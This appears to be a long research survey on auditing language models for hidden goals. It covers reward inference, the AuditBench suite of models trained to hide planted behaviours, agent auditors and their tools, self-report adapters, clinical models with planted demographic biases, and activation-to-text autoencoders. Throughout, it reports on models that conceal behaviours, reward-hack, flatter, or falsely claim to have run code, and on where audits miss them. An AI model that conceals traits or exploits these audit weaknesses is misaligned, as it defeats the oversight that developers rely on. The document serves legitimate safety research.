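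Training an agent on the inferred reward is the most demanding test in the study. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that training on a wrongly inferred reward tends to push an agent into situations unlike those the reward was learned from, where it scores well on the inferred reward but badly on the true one. To pass this test, a reward must be roughly right over a wider range of outputs than the original pairs covered.

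However, two models can behave alike without having the same goal. The maze agents that seek doors and those that seek red things, for example, act the same when every door is red. In the toxicity experiment, the two runs started from the same model, and the researchers compared them on toxicity, average reward and distance from the baseline. If the true objective had also favoured one company's products, and none of the test prompts had involved shopping, the comparison would have looked just as good.

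Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show how loosely a reward of this kind is tied to a goal. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from the baseline. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, the reward for output *o* to prompt *x* satisfies

*R*(*x*, *o*) = *β* log(*π*_E(*o*|*x*) / *π*₀(*o*|*x*)) + a constant for each prompt

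where *π*_E and *π*₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the baseline give to the output. Anyone can calculate the right-hand side for two models that produce the same range of outputs, whatever kind of training separates them. A reward that explains the change therefore always exists, even if the trained model has no goal in any stronger sense. Beigi and colleagues accept that their method need not recover the reward used in training.

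They tested it on Llama 2 7B with five known reward models. The inferred rewards agreed with the true ones on 84% to 88% of pairs. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards, and GPT-4 preferred the new models' outputs to those of the original models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In another comparison, training directly on the pairs without building a separate reward function came slightly closer to 50%, at 49.6% against 48.1%, so it is possible to match a model's behaviour closely without producing a readable account of its objective.

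### Goals outside the feature set

Suppose a trained model avoids politics, and the political text in the auditor's prompts is usually rude. If the features record rudeness but not politics, each new pair seems to confirm that the model avoids rudeness. The posterior narrows around a reward that wrongly predicts how the model treats polite political text. More generally, Fan and colleagues note that when no setting of a statistical model matches reality, the posterior usually concentrates on the closest available setting, and its stated margins of error are in general not valid, even with unlimited data.

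More careful tracking of uncertainty doesn't solve this. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. They propose inferring the constant equivalent to *α* along with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. In one example, a robot arm's features were efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a laptop, but a simulated person demonstrated how to keep a cup away from someone's body. The robot's belief spread out over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of the constant, a sign that no weighting of its features explained the demonstration.

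The Alignment Auditor keeps *α* fixed, but an auditor could add this check. It would probably be weaker for language models. Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing feature can look like slight noise, especially when the available features are expressive. Thousands of averaged activations are expressive in this sense, because they can approximate many goals that they don't represent directly. The share of pairs ordered correctly doesn't show whether a feature is missing either. About a quarter of the toxicity pairs went against the inferred reward, either because both models choose words partly at random or because the features omit something.

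Beigi and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which removes one restriction. However, they need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of gaming to identify which parts of the inferred reward reflect it. They acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unanticipated behaviour.

A wrong assumption about what else the model could have output can also mislead the auditor. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a pack of peanuts. A robot that is wrong about what else the shopper could have chosen may conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the worst case, the robot's belief moves towards the opposite of the true reward. Similarly, an auditor who didn't know that a separate filter blocked some of a language model's outputs would mistake the filter's effects for the model's preferences.

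The model's choices may also fail to reflect its preferences. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to GPT-OSS-20B, the small model that picked up useless keys in earlier grid experiments. The inferred values predicted 45.2% of its moves in new cases, and 29.2% when it had to move without reasoning first. Guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. In three failures the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

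### What the toxicity experiment made easy

Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could choose prompts likely to produce toxic text, and they had something to compare with in the third stage. An auditor who did not know a model's objective would have to guess which prompts matter. The auditor could still retrain a baseline and compare it with the audited model, but only on behaviour that someone had thought to measure.

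They also had a copy of the model from before the training they were auditing. Developers keep such copies, but outside auditors with black-box access may not get them. Even with one, the method detects only what the later training changed. A goal that both models learned in pretraining affects both outputs in a pair equally and leaves little or no trace in Δ*φ*. The maze agents, which kept valuing objects from their first stage of training, show why an auditor might care about such goals.

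Finally, the models had no reason to conceal anything. If a model hid some behaviour whenever it recognised a test, the posterior would narrow around the objective that fits its behaviour in tests.

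## AuditBench: searching 56 language models for planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models that, unlike those in the toxicity experiment, have hidden traits. It also introduces an automated auditor that tries to identify each model's trait. The 56 are model organisms, meaning models that researchers have deliberately given a known hidden trait so that they can score audit methods against the truth.

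### Fourteen behaviours and four kinds of training

All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours appear in almost any conversation, such as flattering users or trying to make them emotionally attached. Others need a trigger. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treat everyone else normally, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

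The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the resulting models disclosed their behaviour too readily to be a realistic test, so the researchers also trained the models not to disclose it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of concealing gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

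Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a blog post about the benchmark's first version that models trained on documents disclosed their planted behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before the concealment training and about 2% after its stronger form. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did.

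### The investigating agent and its tools

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The researchers told it that PRISM-4 had a planted behaviour and asked it to identify that behaviour. The agent talks to PRISM-4, keeps a log of its hypotheses and writes a file on each candidate behaviour. Once it has produced 25,000 tokens, it must cut its candidates to ten or fewer. Another language model then compares the remaining candidates with the planted behaviour, and the audit counts as a success if any of them captures it.

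Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool to chat. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

Three of the tools get text from the model in other ways. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. A model may reveal things in these formats that it conceals when it answers as the assistant.

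Each of these tools also has a bulk version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, using a hint if the agent gives one, and the agent receives all the results together. Another tool supplies 50 summaries of tests run by Petri, an open-source system in which one language model invents scenarios to test another.

The remaining five tools require white-box access. Two of them use steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes:

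*h*′ = *h* + *cv*

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the difference between the activations for two contrasting texts, and *c* sets the strength of the change. One steering tool calculates *v* from an honest and a dishonest answer. The other uses replies that open by inviting disclosure and replies with ordinary openings.

The last three tools describe the model's activations on 50 fixed prompts:

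- A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into features, many of which people can label with a topic.
- The logit lens takes the calculation that normally turns the model's final activations into a prediction of the next token and applies it to an earlier layer. The result shows which words the model favours partway through.
- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations in English. Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, also turn activations into text.

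### Success rates by tool, training and behaviour

The blog post gave a success rate of about 37% for the agent with chat alone and over 50% for the best tools. The researchers later found an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The revised paper gives these figures:

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
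|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Bulk user sampling | 53.2% |
| Bulk prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three prompting tools helped only when a second model wrote the prompts in bulk, and most of the improvement came from models trained on documents. Bulk text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those models after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall rate was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are the same size, which implies a rate of about 31% for the models trained on conversations. Text completion may suit the document-trained models because it resembles the way they learned their behaviour.

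Across all configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which was trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training. No tool raised the success rate in the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The white-box tools helped mainly in the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In both groups with the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse on average.

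Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion, and it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. With the Petri summaries, it found that concern in only 37. But the summaries helped it find deference to users who are wrong, which it detected in 41 audits, up from 17 with chat alone. An auditor who chose a single tool by its average success rate would miss these differences.

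### One successful audit

The model that favours Anthropic's researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely found its behaviour through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. With bulk user sampling, the agent found it in 14 of 16 audits of a model that had learned it from conversations. A successful audit went like this:

1. The agent called the tool, and the second language model wrote a varied set of conversation openings.
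2. PRISM-4 wrote the next user message for each opening. Some of these imaginary users introduced themselves as researchers at Anthropic.
3. The agent noticed the repeated mention of Anthropic and suspected that the user's employer mattered.
4. It spoke to PRISM-4 as a researcher from Anthropic and as people from other AI companies.
5. PRISM-4 gave the Anthropic researcher nothing but praise and responded normally to the others.
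6. The agent put this difference in its final list, and the scoring model marked the audit as a success.

User sampling worked because the training conversations included users from Anthropic. The planting stage trained the model only on the assistant's side of those conversations, but the model still learned something about who the users were. User sampling gave the agent a clue, which the agent confirmed with an ordinary comparison in chat.

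### Why evidence often failed to help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often left good tools unused. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never used it. When agents used prefilling, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

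Noisy tools also distracted the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these audits, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, which led agents to pursue false leads.

Finally, agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model was writing code just to pass the tests. A clue is much easier to recognise when you already know the answer, so testing the tool alone can make it look more useful than it is.

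Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents may narrow the gap. Today's strongest models are far more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a current auditor could achieve. The comparison between tools may also change, because the bulk tools mostly do work that a better agent could do itself.

### How context changes an auditor's results

A stronger auditor can still give unstable results. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) used Petri to test how the material given to an auditor affects what it finds. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the models under test were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The auditors looked for three behaviours in coding tasks: obeying harmful instructions, supporting bad changes under pressure from a user, and reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds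 on impossible tasks.

Some auditors received nothing extra. Others received either an open-source codebase to draw on or records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. The researchers ran 20 audits for each combination, and three other models scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for reward hacking:

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark records |
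|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, although the model never changed. The records given to auditors came with the abstract of the benchmark paper, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The auditors had apparently learned what kind of test to build rather than weaknesses specific to the target.

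The effect of the records disappeared when the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking. The codebase still lowered scores in three of the four pairs. It may have limited the auditor's choice of scenarios, or made the scenarios realistic enough that the target behaved better. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

A low score from an automated audit can therefore mean either that the target behaves well or that the auditor built a poor test. To compare two models fairly, researchers would at least need to use the same auditor with the same material. Trying several auditors would show how much the result depends on the auditor.

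### What ten guesses can and cannot show

AuditBench's success rate measures how often the agent's list includes the planted behaviour. With the best tool, 42% of the lists didn't include it, and the others could also contain up to nine wrong answers. If every list had ten entries and each successful list had one match, about 6% of all entries would be right. The scoring model can pick out the match because it knows the planted behaviour, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to investigate every entry.

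The success rate also does not measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a normal model, because all 56 models have one. The researchers told the agent this and encouraged it to finish with close to ten candidates if it had evidence for that many. An agent with these instructions would probably list candidates for an unmodified model too, so getting a list is little evidence of a hidden trait.

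Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models had a hidden behaviour, and a better agent never raised false alarms. With a 58% success rate, it would clear 942 models, of which 42 (4.5%) would still have a hidden behaviour. With the 22.2% rate from the hardest group, it would clear 978, of which 78 (8%) would have one. The chance was 10% before the audit, so passing would be weak evidence that a model had no hidden behaviour. The auditor also wouldn't know which rate applied, because that depends on how the model acquired its behaviour.

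Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate of 35.5% implies, because the chance of success varies with the behaviour. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance, 16 audits would find almost any behaviour at least once. With chat alone, the agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, so changing the tool helped more than repeating the audit for this behaviour.

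The score also excludes any fault that nobody planted. Because of the error in the concealment data, some of the original models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. The researchers later found this in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled. An agent that reported it would have earned no credit, although it might have been the most important finding in a real audit, where every trait is unplanned.

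*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a stricter format. Its auditor learns only that a model may have a planted behaviour, and it must give a single guess or answer that there is none. But it is instructed to commit to a guess when the evidence is weak, which makes false alarms more likely.

An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by comparing the model with a control. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train both models on examples of the suspected behaviour, letting only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to learn to show it openly. The method separated seven smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen, even though the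 training examples were related to the planted behaviours but were not exact examples of them.

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When the researchers let 5% of the parameters change, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as it did after unrestricted training. For two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in the model, the figure was 0%. But the auditor has to name a behaviour first, and the researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

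### Training a model to report on itself

Researchers can also train a model to describe its own behaviour, rather than searching it from outside. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 this way on 770 short examples. In each example, the assistant answers a school-level question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The assistant's first answer is wrong in half of the examples.

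The researchers tested the model on four long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking flights for a conference while always choosing one expensive airline. The prompt included an instruction to keep the objective secret. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had one. They scored the answers by F1, which is 1 when a model's answers disclose every secret objective and never report one it doesn't have. The trained model scored 0.98, and the original scored 0 because its answer was always no. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

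The model had to learn to make mistakes as well as admit them. When the researchers trained it only on the admissions, they recovered no details by questioning it. The full training also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72% to 61%. Some of its honesty may therefore have come from disobeying the developer, although the researchers doubt this was the main cause. The largest difference from AuditBench is that the model could read its secret objective in the prompt. A model that acquired an objective in training might be unable to describe it.

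In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had learned its secret in training. They put the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The adapter stays off while the model answers, so it can't affect the answer, then switches on to review it. Their test model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that exploits invented biases in reward models, for example by mentioning the populations of countries for no reason, and conceals this.

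| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The test model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The test model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Leaving reward hacking and related topics out of the adapter's training barely changed the result. Some reviews named the fictional study that had introduced the biases, which suggests the adapter drew on what the model had learned. The comparison with ordinary Llama is weaker evidence for this, because that model had no training as a reviewer.

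A 4.7% false alarm rate can also be a problem when bad answers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers were biased, the adapter would flag about 97 of them along with 465 clean ones.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tested self-reporting on AuditBench again in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours and trained one adapter to make all of them describe what they had learned. With the adapter attached, 50 of AuditBench's 56 models described their planted behaviour correctly at least some of the time. An investigating agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. These figures predate the revised results, in which bulk text completion reached 58.0%, so the adapter may no longer have a clear lead.

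The adapter has a high false positive rate. It often describes the behaviours it was trained to report even when a model doesn't have them. It can also reveal behaviours without revealing the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on the same kind of reward-exploiting model that Dietz and colleagues had used. The model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated that it was trying to please reward models. An auditor would still have had to infer that objective.

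*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, November 2026) improved this kind of adapter by averaging the parameters of fine-tuned models to create extra training examples. On the Qwen versions of AuditBench, the share of self-reports that named the planted behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. For models that had learned from documents and had the stronger concealment training, the share rose by only 0.36 points. Yet bulk text completion had succeeded in 82.6% of audits of the Llama models with that training. The two methods may therefore fail on different kinds of model, which would be a reason to use both.

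## Clinical language models with planted biases

AuditBench's success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted each behaviour. It is therefore unclear how well they predict success with traits that nobody planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted biases in language models that answer clinical questions, measured how realistic the resulting models were, and sent an auditing agent to find the biases. A medical model might plausibly absorb biases like these by accident:

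- If the patient is a woman, the model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis.
- If the patient is 19, 23 or 28 years old, it recommends aggressive treatment.
- If the patient is Asian, it prefers a low-intensity drug or dose.

### How the researchers planted the biases

For each bias, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,500 multiple-choice cases with the trigger, such as a young patient, and 500 in which the patient belonged to another group. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose the biased option in the first set and the clinically correct one in the second. The biased option was also correct in half of the trigger cases. If it had always been correct, the model could have learned ordinary medicine instead of the bias, but the model would have lost too much accuracy if the option had always been wrong.

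The researchers trained the models only on the final choice. When they later prompted a model to reason step by step, it wrote out its reasoning as it had learned to do before this training. Unlike AuditBench's models, these models were not trained to conceal anything.

Wang and colleagues varied the training method and settings to produce 603 candidate models. To qualify, a model had to choose the biased option often when the trigger was present and seldom when it was absent. For the age bias, this meant at least 60% of the time with the trigger and at most 30% without it, compared with 30% and 23% for the original Llama. Of the candidates, 163 qualified: 61 with the race bias, 59 with the gender bias and 43 with the age bias.

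### Criteria for a good model organism

Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should behave like the model it came from, except for the planted trait. They measured this in several ways.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| The bias is present | How often the model picks the biased option with and without the trigger |
| Abilities are intact | General knowledge, chat quality and accuracy on ordinary medical questions |
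| Reasoning looks natural | Whether another model can tell its maths solutions from the original model's |
| Activations look natural | Whether the change in its activations on unrelated text gives the bias away |

The last three produce scores where 1 means indistinguishable from the original. For example, if the judge of the maths solutions is right a fraction *d* of the time, the score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1. A judge who is only guessing gives a score of 1, and one who is right 75% of the time gives 0.5.

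Models trained to prefer one answer over another kept more of their medical accuracy than models trained to imitate a single answer. The most realistic models came from averaging the biased model's parameters with the original's:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*_original + *qW*_biased

With *q* = 0.8, one age-biased model chose the biased option about as often as before. At 0.6 and below, it no longer qualified.

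### The audit and its tools

The auditor was Gemma 4 31B. The researchers told it that the model being audited had medical training and might or might not be biased, and showed it ten of that model's answers. Three came from cases with the trigger, two from cases with the patient's group changed, and five from general medical questions. Accuracy was similar in all three sets, so the auditor couldn't find the bias just by studying the wrong answers.

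The agent then had up to 15 turns to question the model and could use clinical cases of its own. At the end, it gave a verdict and described any bias it had found. Another model scored this description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true bias. The researchers averaged the scores from three audits of each model.

In the black-box condition, the agent had only the model's answers and written reasoning. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three white-box tools: honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder, or a Jacobian lens. The first two resembled AuditBench's tools. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform an activation.

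The agent did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. All three white-box tools improved its race scores, but honesty steering lowered its age scores by an average of 0.21 points. In one race-biased model, the Jacobian lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage" and "minimal", and the score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In one age-biased model, steering produced a reply about lithium, a drug not in the case. The agent suspected a lithium shortcut and never tested the effect of the patient's age, and the score fell from 3.11 to 1.

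### Stated and unstated bias

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's written reasoning explicitly used the bias when the model chose the biased option.

| Bias | Biased answers with the bias stated | Average turns used in black-box audits |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 79% | 3.1 |
| Gender | 44% | 3.3 |
| Age | 9% | 4.1 |

The more often a model stated its bias, the better the agent tended to describe that bias. Across all 163 models, the rank correlation between this rate and the black-box audit score was 0.79.

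But the correlation combines models with three biases that differ in other ways too. If every race-biased model ranked above every gender-biased one on both measures, and every gender-biased one above every age-biased one, the correlation would still be 0.88 even with no relationship among models that share a bias. The reported figure could come entirely from differences between the biases, so it does not show that making a given model more talkative would make its bias easier to find.

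In 91% of the age-biased answers, the reasoning did not explicitly use the patient's age, so someone reviewing one answer at a time would have little evidence of the bias. The white-box tools helped more consistently with racial bias, which models already tended to state, than with age bias, where they might have been expected to help most.

An auditor can still find an unstated bias by comparing answers. Changing a patient's age in a written case is easy, but a reliable comparison requires many cases. If a model chooses aggressive treatment for 60% of young patients and 30% of older ones, an auditor needs about 42 separate cases of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The agent could ask at most 15 questions and usually asked about four. Its poor results on age may therefore reflect the question limit and how the agent used it more than the limits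 of black-box auditing.

### The case for planted traits

Wang and colleagues knew which biases, if any, had been planted in each model, so they could score 1,956 audits (three per model in each of four conditions) and compare the tools on identical problems. Audits of the cost-predicting hospital algorithm could not be scored this way, because nobody knows how many other faults it had.

*Three types of model organism* gives another argument for what it calls worst-case organisms, in which researchers make the planted trait as hard as possible to find. If finding a planted trait is strictly harder than finding a natural one, a tool that finds the planted trait should find the natural one too. The essay counts AuditBench's models as worst-case organisms. One commenter objected that model organisms can show a failure is possible but can never prove it is absent.

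Biologists face a related problem with mice and fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes continuing questions about how these organisms represent other systems and what justifies choosing them.

### Unusually clear traces

The argument from worst cases fails if planting a trait makes it easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found evidence that it often does. They studied 33 model organisms trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. For each, they ran the model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

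*δ* = average of (*h*_trained − *h*_original)

Adding a multiple of *δ* to the activations of a model trained on baking facts made it respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake baking. An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even with ten times as many chances to question the models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

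Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They gave models of about 1 billion parameters three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts, and used up to seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real trait might arise.

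Both studies suggest that a high score on conventional model organisms can overstate how well a tool would do on a natural trait. Their results differ on whether mixing unrelated text into the training data helps. Minder and colleagues found that it greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons, and mixing made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four. In the clinical models, adding chat data made the written reasoning look less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the chats.

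The clinical models largely avoid the trace that Minder and colleagues found. On average, at most about 1% of the words decoded from their activation differences were relevant to the bias. But other traces can reveal that a model has been altered. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models mentioned the fictional assistant or its developer in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the benchmark's core results came from the Llama versions. Another group commented that a tool for finding such leaks detected AuditBench's behaviours 73% of the time on average, more than any other tool evaluated so far.

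Planting a trait can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 organisms from an earlier study so that each kept its hidden decision rule but lost less of its general ability. The logit lens improved most on the organisms that regained the most ability. But more realistic organisms are not always easier to read. Among the clinical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality. The agent's scores had little connection with realism, and of 60 correlations between a realism measure and an audit score, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

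### Knowing that there is something to find

The clinical auditor could answer that the model was clean, so it received less of a hint than AuditBench's agent. But like AuditBench, the study included only models with planted traits, so it provides no false alarm rate.

The ten starting answers also made the agent's task easier. The medical exams that supplied the original questions rarely mention a patient's race, so the researchers had to add it. An auditor who drew ten questions from those exams at random would probably never have seen the race bias, so choosing which questions to ask may be the hardest part of a real audit.

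According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The paper evaluates tools on models' ordinary behaviour, using experiments that change the input. It scores a tool by how much better another model predicts the results with the tool than without it. The experiments supply a known answer without planting anything, although someone still has to choose which changes to test.

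### Comparing a model with a reference panel

Another way to search for an unknown trait is to look for what makes a model different from its peers. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Run four reference models on the same text and train a shared set of features, the atlas, that can reconstruct the activations of all four.
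2. Run the new model on ordinary text and fit a matrix *D* that reconstructs its activations *h* as closely as possible from the atlas features *z*.
3. Subtract the reconstruction, which leaves the remainder *r* = *h* − *Dz*.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on the remainder, and rank its features by how much more active they are in transcripts that show a suspected objective than in control transcripts.

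Researchers planted three objectives in versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs across both models. In Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a feature set shared with one other model. Suppressing the top six features from the remainder reduced how often the models expressed the objectives from 100% to 0%.

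This near-perfect result shows that the method can locate a mechanism once an auditor knows which conversations reveal it, but not that it can discover an unknown objective. The ranking relied on transcripts that Wu and Che already knew contained the objective, and anyone who read them would have noticed the dessert brand. An auditor willing to inspect a dozen or so features would also often have found the objective with the other methods.

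The comparison may also favour the atlas because its final autoencoder trained on the transcripts themselves, whereas each alternative trained on 400 million tokens. Its higher rank might therefore come partly from the training text rather than from subtracting what the models have in common. The atlas's top features also separated the two kinds of transcript no more sharply than the alternatives' did.

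The planted objectives were easy to isolate because none of the reference models had them. A natural bias may be more widespread. If all the reference models had learned from similar medical texts to treat young patients more aggressively, the atlas could absorb that tendency, and little of it would appear in the remainder.

Wu and Che also examined a trait that nobody had planted, so they had no known answer to score against. When they left Qwen out of the panel, the remainder contained features related to emergency powers, media suspension and law and order. Suppressing these features reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and its law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%, with almost no effect on unrelated questions. They point out that a panel including models with training more like Qwen's might have absorbed the same features, so the finding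 describes how Qwen differs from four particular models.

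## Translating Claude's internal activity into text

The white-box tools in AuditBench and the clinical audits mostly produced word lists or labelled features, which the auditor had to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Unlike an activation oracle, it doesn't need a question, so an auditor can use it before suspecting anything in particular. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method and reported how it had helped in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

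### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The original model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train on, so the researchers score the rebuilt activation instead. Training reduces the loss

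*L* = E[‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²]

where *h* is an activation scaled to length 1, *z* is the verbaliser's description of it, and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. E averages over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²]

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced an error of 0.4 and the NLA produced 0.12, the FVE would be 1 − 0.12/0.4 = 0.7.

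An ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation instead of a word, so both copies first learn from examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that stop at random points and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of to continue them. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This training typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

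Reinforcement learning then repeats the following steps without any summaries:

1. Collect a batch of activations from the original model.
2. Have the verbaliser describe them.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild each activation from its description, and measure the error.
4. Make descriptions that led to a small error more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the verbaliser's initial style.
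5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions also became more informative in tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. In one test, classifying the text the model had read, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

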